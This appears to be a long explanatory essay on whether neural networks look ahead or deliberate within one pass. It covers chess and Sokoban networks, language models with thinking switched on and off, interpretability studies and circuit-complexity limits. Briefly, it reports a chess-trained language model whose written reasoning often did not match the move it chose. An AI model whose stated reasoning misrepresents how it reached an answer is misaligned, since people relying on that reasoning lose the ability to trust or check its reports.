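In a general set of puzzles, 57% of the overridden solutions involved sacrificing a piece, compared with 26% of the solutions the network got right. In a larger set of 8,648 overridden puzzles, nearly half ended in checkmate, often in only two moves. The network usually played a quiet, safe move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, its estimate of its chances of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

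The researchers repeated Jenner's three experiments on these puzzles and found similar but somewhat weaker signs of look-ahead. They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. To test this, they made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats by adding a fixed set of numbers near the end of its computation. This recovered the solution in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

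On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change recovered 62.4% of the overridden solutions. The network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 it had previously solved. The change seems to do more than keep solutions from being overridden, since it also let the network solve about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before.

The final layers usually improve the network's play, which gained about 600 rating points between the second-last layer and the last. Safe moves are normally sensible, but they often aren't in puzzles, which are a biased sample of positions. Miłosz's puzzle-trained network suggests that correcting the preference for safe moves to solve more puzzles could make the network play worse games.

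The result shows how look-ahead in a single pass differs from explicit search. Once a search program has found a forced checkmate, it plays it, because its rule for choosing moves requires it to. In the network, habits learned from millions of games sometimes override the look-ahead. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's usual search on the puzzles where this happened, it favoured the correct move in 99.4% of them.

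### Unfamiliar positions

If the network has learned something general, it should handle positions unlike those in its training. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network the same size as DeepMind's on the same positions. They first removed every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Their network outputs a move directly, in one pass, and nothing prevents it from outputting an illegal one.

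| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Starting positions with the back row shuffled | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Invented boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's knowledge of how pieces move carried over to new boards, but its judgement of which moves are good carried over much less well. The third row makes the difficulty look greater than it is, because there are many reasonable ways to open a game and the network can choose a different move from Stockfish without playing badly. This explanation does not apply to the last row.

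Whole games are a better test. The researchers entered the network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in ordinary chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the back row at the start. Against mostly unknown opponents on Lichess, its ratings in the two variants were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled start handicaps both sides, while Stockfish searches for its moves whatever the start. The two ratings come from separate pools, so they aren't directly comparable, but the network ranked above 48.5% of players in ordinary chess and 42.9% in Chess960, which is also a small drop.

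They also tried Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network came last, although it won 107 of its 500 games, more of them as Black than as White. Ordinary Stockfish couldn't play Horde because it is built to play for checkmate, so the researchers had to use an adapted version. As with noughts and crosses, a search program adjusts easily to a new rule once somebody has written it in, which wasn't possible with the network.

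These ratings are far below the 2895 of DeepMind's network. The ratings come from different player pools, but the networks were also trained differently. Mészáros's network learned only the best move in each position, while DeepMind's learned a value for every legal move, which gave it about 30 times as many examples. When Ruoss and colleagues compared the two approaches with smaller networks, learning the values gave 83% accuracy on puzzles, compared with 66% for learning the best move. They traced most of that difference to the amount of data.

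### Can one pass count as deliberation?

Leela's network seems to deliberate a little within a single pass, at least in difficult puzzles. It represents later moves, and these representations affect which move it chooses. When two lines are equally good, it represents both. We would say that a person who did this before moving had thought ahead.

But she could also think for longer when the position was hard, whereas the network uses the same 15 layers for every position. This fixed number of layers also limits which problems the network can solve in one pass. Research on Sokoban shows what a network can do without that restriction. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make the puzzle impossible to finish, unlike in Kirsh's jigsaw.

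In 2024 Adrià Garriga-Alonso and colleagues studied a Sokoban network that carries its internal numbers over from one step to the next. They could predict its later actions from these numbers, and change those actions by changing the numbers. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could read from such a network where it planned to push the boxes, and that altering this plan altered its moves. The network solved more levels when given a few extra steps of computation before its first move. In hard levels, it sometimes walked in circles before pushing anything, which gave it the extra steps.

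Nobody programmed any of these networks to plan, but it is hard to deny that the Sokoban network does, since its plans improve when it takes longer. It is less clear that Leela deliberates in a single pass. It has some of the parts of deliberation, but it can't extend its look-ahead and doesn't always act on it. "Searchless" is therefore a safer description than "non-deliberative". The chess results show that a program can play very well without explicit search when choosing a move, but not that it can do so without looking ahead. Evidence from inside Leela's network suggests that it does look ahead in hard positions.

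Written reasoning isn't a reliable sign either. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a language model to name the best chess move immediately, then had it write out its reasoning and rewarded it for good answers. It played better, but its reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. A model that had first learned to write out whole lines of play did about as well, and its reasoning matched its moves.

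## How much do language models lose when they answer without reasoning first?

Many language models now have a "thinking" mode that users can switch off, so researchers can compare the same model with and without reasoning, much as they compared Leela's network with and without search. Without reasoning, the models lose almost no correct answers on easy judgements, but some lose more than half of them on questions that combine several facts. However, several of the published comparisons don't test direct answers.

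### When "thinking off" leaves room to think

Switching off thinking stops a model from writing separate reasoning before its reply, but the model can still work through steps in the reply itself. Suppose we ask which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died. A model that begins its reply with "Picasso died in 1973" has written down an intermediate step, even though the software reports zero thinking tokens (small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The model answers directly only if it starts with the album.

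The required output format often shows whether a model reasoned before answering. In *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026), models labelled the sentiment of a text and then explained the label, so the explanation came too late to help. In *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), models predicted a particular person's survey answers directly, with thinking turned off. Both studies test direct answers, or something very close.

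*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares short reasoning with long reasoning. Every model had to write down its evidence, its preferred interpretation and an alternative before classifying an object in the night sky, so even with thinking off, the models wrote about 450 to 650 tokens each time. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) had models decide which of two answers to a question was better. Its estimates of how much computation the models used suggest that they wrote more than just a verdict even with thinking off.

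Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave several models factual questions in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. This case is the hardest to classify as answering with or without reasoning, because the models had to put the final answer on its own line after "Answer:", which left room to write out steps first.

| Task and model | Study | Thinking off | Thinking on | What the model did with thinking off |
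|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts, GPT-5 | Zhao and colleagues | 20.1 | 41.4 | Unclear |
| Questions combining several facts, GPT-5 | Zhao and colleagues | 14.6 | 64.9 | Unclear |
| The same questions, GPT-5 mini | Zhao and colleagues | 22.0 | 47.1 | Unclear |
| Classifying objects in the sky, Claude Opus 4.7 | Chen and colleagues | 48.9 | 60.6 | Reasoned briefly |
| Judging answers on reasoning tasks, Qwen3 4B | Jayarao and colleagues | 77.1 | 96.1 | Probably reasoned briefly |
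| Judging ordinary chat answers, Qwen3 4B | Jayarao and colleagues | 95.1 | 96.1 | Probably reasoned briefly |
| Choosing among 27 emotions, Qwen3 32B | Huang and Wang | 34.7 | 41.6 | Answered directly |
| Positive or negative film review, Qwen3 32B | Huang and Wang | 98.2 | 98.6 | Answered directly |
| Predicting survey answers, Qwen3 30B | Kinzinger and Hartmann | 76.2 | 76.7 | Answered directly |

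All the scores are out of 100, but the studies calculated them differently, so only scores in the same row are comparable. Where a model still reasoned briefly with thinking off, its row probably understates how much its score would drop if it answered directly.

### Facts that a direct answer misses

The obscure facts come from SimpleQA, a test with questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. GPT-5 got twice as many right when it reasoned first, using an average of 477 tokens, even though reasoning might seem useless for questions whose answers a person either knows or doesn't. On FRAMES, the test that requires combining several facts, reasoning more than quadrupled its score.

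Part of the gain from thinking on FRAMES comes from GPT-5 declining fewer questions. Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only when it was sure. It declined 75% of the questions without thinking and about 20% with thinking. Of the questions it tried, it got 58% right without thinking and 81% with thinking. If it had tried as many questions without thinking as with it, and still got 58% of them right, its score would have been 47%, 18 points below its score with thinking. The true gap in ability is probably larger, because the questions it skipped were probably harder than the ones it tried.

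GPT-5 mini gives a cleaner comparison, because the researchers didn't tell it to hold back. With thinking, its FRAMES score still more than doubled. On SimpleQA, its correct answers rose only from 15% to 22%, but its wrong answers fell from 82% to 41%, mostly because it left more questions unanswered.

Thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned. Zhao and colleagues express this with a result from information theory. For a given question, let *A* be the correct answer, *M* the trained model, *T* everything the model writes and *R* its final reply. Then

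*I*(*A*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*A*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing tells us about another. The model produces its text without looking anything up, so the text can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. Suppose the question is somebody's birthday, the model has no information about it, and all 365 days are equally likely. A related formula then limits accuracy to 12% however long the model writes. (The formula is generous, since a guess would be right 0.3% of the time.)

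GPT-5 must therefore have stored some information about many of the answers it missed without thinking. The two small Qwen3 models in the study apparently had stored little of the information SimpleQA tests, because they got about 4% of its questions right with or without thinking. On FRAMES, where they could combine facts they had stored, thinking roughly doubled their scores, from 8% or 9% to 17% or 18%.

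A little reasoning was usually enough. When o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens, its accuracy hardly changed. Longer reasoning also made little difference to GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of very obscure questions, but raised it from 41% to 53% when the model could also search for documents.

Claude Sonnet 4 gained only two or three points from thinking on either test. It got 50% on FRAMES with thinking off, more than twice any other model's score in that mode. It may have been better at combining facts without writing out the steps, or it may have written them in its visible reply, and the scores don't show which.

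### Looking, judging and labelling

The astronomy test used 1,500 alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, which repeatedly photographs the northern sky and reports anything that changes. Each model received three small images and some measurements, and chose among five classes, such as a supernova, an asteroid or a false alarm. Guessing would get 20%. Compared with brief reasoning, longer reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 12 points and GPT-5.4's by 7. Human experts got 31% on a small sample. An automated system produced the labels, so all these scores measure agreement with that system.

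The accuracy of the smallest model, Qwen3.5 4B, fell from 22% to 8% when it reasoned first, mostly because it ran out of tokens before answering. It wrote an average of 16,623 tokens against a limit of 20,000, and the margins of error that Chen and colleagues report imply that it gave a usable classification for only about 320 of the 1,500 alerts. It was right on roughly 40% of those, though it may have finished mainly the easier ones.

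When models judged other models' answers, the benefit of reasoning first depended on how hard the answers were to tell apart. Qwen3 4B gained one point on ordinary chat, but 19 points on both chat answers chosen to be difficult and reasoning tasks. Guessing between two answers would score 50%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below that on the difficult chat answers both with and without reasoning first.

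Judging whether answers were safe was an exception. Thinking raised Qwen3 4B's score from 84% to 88%, but a checklist raised it to 95% without thinking. According to the checklist, for example, a good refusal is clear and doesn't repeat the harmful material. As with expert systems, people had done some of the reasoning beforehand and written down the result.

The sentiment study shows a similar pattern. Across seven models, thinking first changed scores for classifying film reviews as positive or negative by −0.9 to +2.1 points. When the models had to choose among 27 emotions, which may mean distinguishing disappointment from sadness, the change ranged from −6.1 to +16.0 points, and six of the seven improved. Huang and Wang also report a drop of 19.9 points on film reviews, but that figure comes from comparing two separately trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. The difference disappeared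 when both models received some labelled examples.

In the survey study, models predicted how 500 people in Germany had answered 183 questions, using up to 766 of each person's other answers. When models had all of these other answers, thinking changed accuracy by about two points at most. A model can do well on this measure by predicting a typical answer for everyone, so Kinzinger and Hartmann also measured how well it predicted which people would give higher answers than others. For Qwen3, the correlation measuring this rose from 0.50 to 0.59 with thinking. But the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3 were trained separately, so the difference may not come from thinking alone.

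Information about the person mattered more. When Qwen3 answered directly, giving it the person's full set of answers instead of only basic facts such as age and education raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.50.

### Letters and ciphers

Tasks that involve single letters are easy for most adults but hard for language models. A model normally receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters. It may receive "strawberry" as two or three tokens, so to count the r's it must have learned how each token is spelled. In 2024, Nan Xu and Xuezhe Ma tested several ways of helping models with such counting problems, including extra training and worked examples, and found that having the model reason before answering was the most reliable.

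The loss can be large on ciphers. In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of three, "dog" becomes "grj". In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and Thomas McCoy had GPT-4 decode single words. When it answered directly, it got almost nothing right at most shifts. When it wrote out each letter and its replacement first, it got about a third right on average. Writing the letters separately also changes the model's input for later passes, because each letter now has its own token.

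### What thinking costs

Turning thinking on raised GPT-5.4's output from 446 to 2,557 tokens per sky alert and made it take five to six times as long. The largest version of Qwen3.5 generated about nine times as many tokens with thinking on and scored nine points higher. Thinking added less computation on the judging task, where Qwen3 4B needed 1.5 to 2.5 times as much, because both modes first had to process a question and two long answers.

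Reasoning first seems least worthwhile on easy tasks. When Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, reasoned before labeling film reviews, it took 12 times as long and gained two points. When it reasoned before labeling text with one of 27 emotions, it took 26 times as long and gained 16 points, which might justify the extra time.

Putting labelled examples in the instructions can replace reasoning with less computation. Examples raised Magistral's direct score on emotions from 22 to 35, close to the 38 it reached by thinking without examples. On shop reviews with five possible ratings, they raised its direct score from 66 to 82, higher than any of its scores with thinking. Both scores with examples are the best across several numbers of examples, so they slightly overstate its performance. The comparison also leaves out the work of labelling the examples, which is another case of amortisation.

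It would make sense for a model to think only when a question needs it, but it is hard to know beforehand which questions do. In the judging study, Qwen3 4B was right both with and without thinking on 93% of ordinary chat comparisons. On the reasoning tasks, it was right only with thinking in 17% of cases, and only without it in 2%.

### Did reasoning only help with mathematics?

In a paper published in September 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues collected results from more than 100 other papers and ran new tests of 14 models on 20 data sets. Chain of thought, in which a model reasons step by step before answering, added an average of 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. On all other tasks it added less than one point, raising the average score from 56.1 to 56.8.

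On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions in subjects from law to physics, up to 95% of the benefit of chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. The written steps mainly helped models carry out calculations, and a model that passed the calculation to a separate program did even better.

OpenAI released o1 in the same month. Earlier models had reasoned in writing mostly because users asked them to, but developers trained o1 and its successors to reason this way by rewarding long reasoning that ended in a correct answer. These models often try an approach, find a mistake and start again, which helps with other tasks as well as arithmetic.

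The newer results partly fit the 2024 finding that reasoning helps mainly with mathematics. Reasoning tasks still show some of the largest gains, and simple sentiment still shows almost none. But thinking now also helps with obscure facts, sky images and fine distinctions between emotions, which involve little or no calculation. It also made an enormous difference on the ARC-AGI grid puzzles. The 2024 summary was fair for the models that Sprague's team tested, but reasoning now helps with a wider range of tasks.

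A larger gap could also mean that direct answers have got worse. Developers who expect people to use the thinking mode have less reason to improve the other mode. OpenAI reported in early 2025 that GPT-4.5, a very large model that doesn't think before replying, got 62.5% on SimpleQA. GPT-5 with thinking got 41%, although it had instructions to answer only when sure. To know what direct answers can achieve, we would have to test models trained to give them, and few of the newest models are trained that way.

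### Arithmetic from partial rules

In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several models, including Llama 3, answer sums directly. The models relied mostly on a small share of their artificial neurons, each of which followed a rule that covered only part of the problem. They had neither memorised the answers nor learned the method taught in schools.

In a simplified example, a model computes 226 − 68. One neuron might respond whenever the answer lies between 150 and 180, and raise the score of every number in that range. Another might respond when the answer ends in 8, and a third when the first number is between 200 and 250. Each is a heuristic because it uses only a little of the information in the problem, but all three raise the score of 158, which ends up highest. Dawes's formulas similarly predicted well by adding up individually weak cues.

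To check that the rules mattered, the researchers switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular sum. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. The model's use of these rules also explains why direct arithmetic is unreliable. If too few rules support the right answer, the model can give a neighbouring number instead. A person using the school method, by contrast, can handle longer numbers by repeating the same steps.

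Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They built a more readable approximation of the network, traced which parts contributed to an answer, and then changed those parts in the original model to see whether the answer changed. For 36 + 59, one set of parts estimated the sum's approximate size. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5, and 95 was the only number consistent with both results.

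The parts of the model that handled 6 and 9 were also active in text with no written sum, such as a reference where the model had to work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. So the model had learned a small reusable skill and not just the answers to common exercises.

### Two steps in one pass

The same team found that the model had done two steps of reasoning without writing the first one down. They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. A representation of Texas inside the network contributed to this answer. When they replaced it with a representation of California, the model answered Sacramento.

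Language models often get two-step questions wrong when they answer directly. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model first has to identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. In 2024, Eden Biran and colleagues suggested that errors happen because the model sometimes identifies the singer only in its later layers, after the layers that could have retrieved the spouse. The researchers copied values from a later layer back into an earlier one and ran the rest of the network again. For up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong, they found at least one choice of layers that produced the right answer.

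Writing "John Lennon" does much the same thing, because the name becomes part of the input and goes through all the layers from the start. This probably explains some of the large gains on FRAMES, where most questions need several facts in sequence.

### How far ahead do models plan?

Claude 3.5 Haiku can plan a rhyme before it starts a line of verse, even though it produces one token at a time. Lindsey's team gave it a line ending in "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of the next line, the network represented possible endings, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

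The model therefore considered at least two targets and chose one several words ahead, with no written reasoning. We would call some of this deliberation if a poet did it, and it resembles the look-ahead inside Leela's chess network. But the researchers chose cases where planning seemed likely, and they said their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

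In ordinary prose, models seem to plan less. In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues used the numbers inside GPT-J at a single token to predict what it would write beyond the next token, and were right nearly half the time at best. But a later word can be predictable without a plan. For example, when a model is about to write "New" in an article about Wall Street, the numbers inside it will already strongly suggest "York".

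Wilson Wu, John Morris and Lionel Levine separated these possibilities in 2024. They trained some models in a way that didn't reward computation at one token for helping to predict later ones. Small models trained this way predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones, apparently because most of the computation that helped with later words was also useful for the next word. The difference grew with model size, so the results for small models may understate how much computation larger models do in preparation for later words.

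### Knowledge or reasoning?

When a model answers without reasoning first, much of its success seems to come from what it learned in training. GPT-4.5's high score on SimpleQA suggests this, since it had more facts available and used no written reasoning. Success at classifying film reviews also fits, since models have seen enormous numbers of them and recognising a favourable one takes no calculation.

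Familiarity affects accuracy even on tasks that seem to require only a method, such as arithmetic. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues counted how often numbers appeared in the text used to train GPT-J and similar models. The models were much more accurate on arithmetic problems with common numbers. In some tests, accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the rarest tenth. Someone who had mastered multiplication would find multiplying by 24 about as easy as multiplying by 23, however often they had seen each number.

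Even so, the models have learned procedures as well as stored answers. The neurons that add last digits work in unfamiliar settings, and replacing Texas with California made the model name California's capital. These procedures are often partial, though, and work best on familiar material.

Even when language models write out their reasoning, their accuracy still depends on how familiar the material is. In the cipher experiment, GPT-4 wrote out its steps letter by letter, and its accuracy ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how likely the decoded word was to appear in ordinary text. Sometimes it made a mistake in the steps but gave the correct word anyway, because the correct word was more familiar.

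## Which tasks are out of reach without step-by-step computation?

A model's direct answers depend heavily on what it has stored, but there are two theoretical reasons to doubt that a big enough store could make step-by-step computation unnecessary. A store with a response for every situation may have to be impossibly large, and a network with a fixed number of layers may have too few stages to finish a long calculation. Both arguments are sound, but their conclusions are more limited than they first appear.

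### A table for every situation

The simplest store is a table like the one for noughts and crosses. If yes-or-no features describe each situation, every extra feature doubles the number of entries. The table needs 1,024 entries for 10 features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30.

In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving robots "universal plans" that contain a ready response to anything that might happen. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, called this an almost universally bad idea. He defined a universal plan as a policy made up only of actions the agent can carry out immediately, which excludes stopping to think.

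A plan can be stored more compactly than as a table, so Ginsberg asked how large an electronic circuit would have to be to produce the right actions. In the simplest case, the plan decides only whether to act, and his argument compares two numbers:

1. With *n* yes-or-no sensors there are 2ⁿ situations. Each could call for acting or not acting, so the number of possible plans is 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ. Three sensors already allow 256 plans.
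2. A circuit of *g* gates, each with two inputs, can take at most 16^*g* × (*g* + *n*)^(2*g* + 1) forms. There are 16 types of gate, and each connection can start from any gate or sensor.

Each circuit produces only one plan, so most plans have no circuit until circuits are allowed enough gates that there are as many possible circuits as plans. This takes about 20 million gates with 30 sensors and about 10¹⁶ with 60.

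The argument assumes that every combination of sensor readings can occur. It also applies to a typical plan among all possible plans, nearly all of which are patternless and useless. The dispute is therefore about whether useful plans have enough pattern to be much smaller than a typical one.

Ginsberg thought that similar situations usually don't call for similar actions. In chess, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. He also imagined someone stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. The person might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it is. But he accepted quick approximate plans for tasks such as video games, and he didn't object to preparing for every reasonably likely event.

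He admitted that the same count seems to show that planning is impossible too, since a computer running a planning program is also a collection of gates. He answered that people do manage to work out what to do, partly because the world behaves predictably.

### Stacking blocks with 152 gates

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that a predictable world helps the other side just as much. The counting argument would also prove that vision is impossible, since a picture has far more pixels than a robot has sensors.

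Ginsberg posed the challenge of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks have more than 362,880 possible arrangements. Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead that copies any stack it is shown, and demonstrated it with 45 blocks, which have about 10⁵⁶ arrangements. Blockhead's decision-making circuit has 152 gates.

Blockhead keeps a few markers, each pointing to one place in the scene. To free a block from under a pile, its circuit moves a marker up until it reaches empty space, moves it back down one block, and puts that block on the table. It repeats this until the block it needs is clear. The circuit never identifies the other blocks in the pile, so a huge number of arrangements lead to the same action.

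The 152-gate count excludes the visual system, which read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of interpreting an image. Blockhead is good evidence that a simple system can handle an enormous number of situations without comparing alternatives, but it takes many small steps to do one job, and the markers and the blocks themselves hold its intermediate results.

*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defends universal plans as a way to trade storage for speed. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) reports that his plans for stacking *N* blocks grow only as *N*³, while the number of situations grows roughly as *N*^*N*. For ten blocks, that is 1,000 versus 10 billion. The plans stay small because their rules contain variables, so a single rule about "any block on top of the one you need" covers every block.

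But not every problem has this much structure. Jonsson and Bäckström (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that for some planning problems no universal plan can be small, quick to use and certain to reach the goal whenever it is reachable, all at once. The proof assumes a conjecture that is stronger than P ≠ NP and that most computer scientists believe. The task becomes easy if we give up either small size or speed. A huge table can be quick to consult, and a small but slow planner can work out a whole plan, carry out only its first action, and then start again.

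Jonsson and Bäckström also describe a result by Bart Selman that, if the same conjecture is true, small universal plans can't always find the *shortest* solution, even for stacking blocks. Blockhead avoids this difficulty by putting everything in its way on the table, which may waste moves.

By the end of the 1989 exchange, the two sides were closer than the titles of their articles suggest. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguishes plans that cover every situation, which he objected to, from plans that cover some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning, which is ordinary amortisation.

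### How a network compresses the table

Kirsh gives a more everyday example, picking up objects. We pick up a heavy textbook differently from a paper container. A robot could use a lookup table that links shapes to grasps, but the right grasp also depends on weight, hardness and smoothness. With, say, 1,000 shapes, 20 orientations, 10 weights, 5 degrees of hardness and 5 of smoothness, the table needs 5 million entries. Kirsh thinks it is easier to estimate the object's centre of mass, find places to grip it from opposite sides, guess the material from the surface, and calculate a grasp from these. The robot then has to calculate, but it still doesn't have to weigh alternatives.

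A trained network also replaces a table with a calculation, though nobody chooses the intermediate quantities. It applies the same weights to every input, so training on one object also changes how it handles similar ones. A weighted sum of 30 binary features needs about 30 numbers, while a table of every combination needs about a billion entries. DeepMind's chess network is also far smaller than a full table for chess. A very good approximation to perfect play does fit into a reasonable number of gates. Ginsberg saw no reason to expect that a universal plan for winning at chess would fit, and he may still be right about perfect play.

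The compression is riskiest for rare cases. Training reduces the average error, and a situation that comes up once in 10 million examples hardly affects the average. In a million training examples, there is a 90% chance that it never appears. The network will then treat it like the common situations it resembles, just as Meehl's formula would predict that the professor with a broken leg will go to the cinema. If there are many exceptions with nothing in common, the network has to store each one separately, as the table would, and the storage it needs grows with their number.

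### A fixed number of layers

A method can be short to describe and still need too many steps for one forward pass. Theorists study this by comparing networks with circuits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, so it measures how many operations have to happen one after another.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. The circuit may get wider as the input gets longer, within limits, but not deeper. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, it may use gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on.

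Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass if the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with the input's length. A small circuit of fixed depth can reproduce the arithmetic in each layer, so stacking these circuits gives a total depth that does not depend on the input's length.

They suggest that this weakness comes from parallel processing, one of the transformer's main strengths. A transformer processes all its input tokens at once, which makes it practical to train on huge amounts of text but leaves few sequential stages.

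TC⁰ still contains many problems, including sorting and multiplying long numbers, so the theorem can't explain why language models make mistakes when they multiply without writing out the steps. Researchers believe that other problems lie outside TC⁰, such as solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a series of one-way links leads from one point to another.

### Five cups

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them.

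| Swap these positions | Order of the cups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| 2 and 3 | C E B D A |
| 1 and 5 | A E B D C |

A person with a pencil can continue like this for a thousand swaps, because each new line depends only on the previous line and the next swap. A model that answers directly has to combine the whole list of swaps within its layers.

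With only two cups, we can use a shortcut and count the swaps, since the cups have changed places if the number is odd. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody knows a constant-depth one for five. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is a complete problem for a class called NC¹, meaning that every problem in the class can be converted into it. Circuits for NC¹ may get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. A constant-depth solution for five cups would therefore show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same class, which most researchers doubt.

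Other tasks contain the same problem. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that it is just as hard to work out the final position on a chessboard from a starting position and a long list of moves. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) gives a similar proof for following five or more objects through a video.

A network can still handle long lists of swaps within this limit, because it can combine them in pairs. It works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2, of swaps 3 and 4, and so on, all at the same time. It then combines those results in pairs, and repeats this until one result is left. Each stage halves the list, so 1,000 swaps take 10 stages and a million take 20. If each stage took five layers, a 100-layer network could in principle handle a million swaps.

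Small transformers trained on this task seem to learn something like this. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* found that some of its models combined the swaps in stages. Others first computed whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, which rules out half of the 120 possible orders. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, transformers needed more layers for longer sequences, as the theory predicts, while an older type of network that reads one item at a time needed only one layer.

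The five-cup task is therefore a relatively easy case. For running an arbitrary computer program for a thousand steps, nobody knows a general way to halve the work at each stage, and the number of layers may have to grow almost as fast as the number of steps.

### What written steps add

A model that writes out the order of the cups after every swap avoids this problem, because each pass only has to apply one swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer gains from different numbers of written steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives a slightly tighter result for short chains of thought. Here *n* is the length of the input.

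| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to *n* | Five cups, and anything else a machine with a fixed number of internal states can do, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

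For a thousand swaps, log *n* is about 10, so a short chain can't hold a thousand arrangements. The result in the last row is impressive but can take a lot of computation. If a problem needs *n*² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens requires writing a million more, and Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model that many times is probably impractical.

A model can also take intermediate steps without writing them out, by running the same layers repeatedly on its internal numbers, as the tiny network for grid puzzles does. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes such models, which can gain at least as much from these repetitions as from the same number of written steps.

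### What the theorems assume

All the claims that transformers can't do something in one pass depend on the unproven assumption that certain complexity classes are different. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that TC⁰ might equal the whole class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Few researchers expect this, but if it were true, constant depth would not rule out any of the tasks discussed here.

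The limits also apply only to inputs above some length, which the theorems don't specify. A particular network with 100 layers might handle every case anyone ever gives it. The theorems are about solving every case correctly, so they don't by themselves rule out a network that is right 99% of the time.

The positive results are limited too, because they show only that suitable weights exist, usually in a slightly idealised transformer, and training may not find them.

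### Experiments on combining steps

Real models tend to fail long before these limits apply. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and its accuracy fell as problems required longer chains of operations. They concluded that the models often matched pieces of a calculation to pieces from their training data.

In the same year, Muru Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 questions such as whether a series of flights connects two cities. The model usually began with "yes" or "no" and then gave false claims to support a wrong answer. When the researchers showed it those claims separately, it identified 87% of them as false. Telling the model to reason before answering removed many of the errors.

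*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested the theory more directly by training small transformers on tasks that included rearranging five items. Writing out intermediate steps greatly raised the models' accuracy, especially for those with few layers.

Newer models can combine a few more facts without writing anything. At the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published a test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age when he died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro, answering immediately, got 60% of these two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones, while GPT-4 got about 10% and 4%. On four-step questions, every model did little or no better than chance.

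Models can complete far longer chains of steps when they reason in writing. In September 2025 Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models a number for each word in a list and had them keep a running total. Large models that didn't reason first could do only a few additions in one reply, while GPT-5 with thinking did more than 1,000. Constant-depth circuits can add up a long list of numbers, so here too direct answers fail more because of what models learn than because of the theoretical limit.

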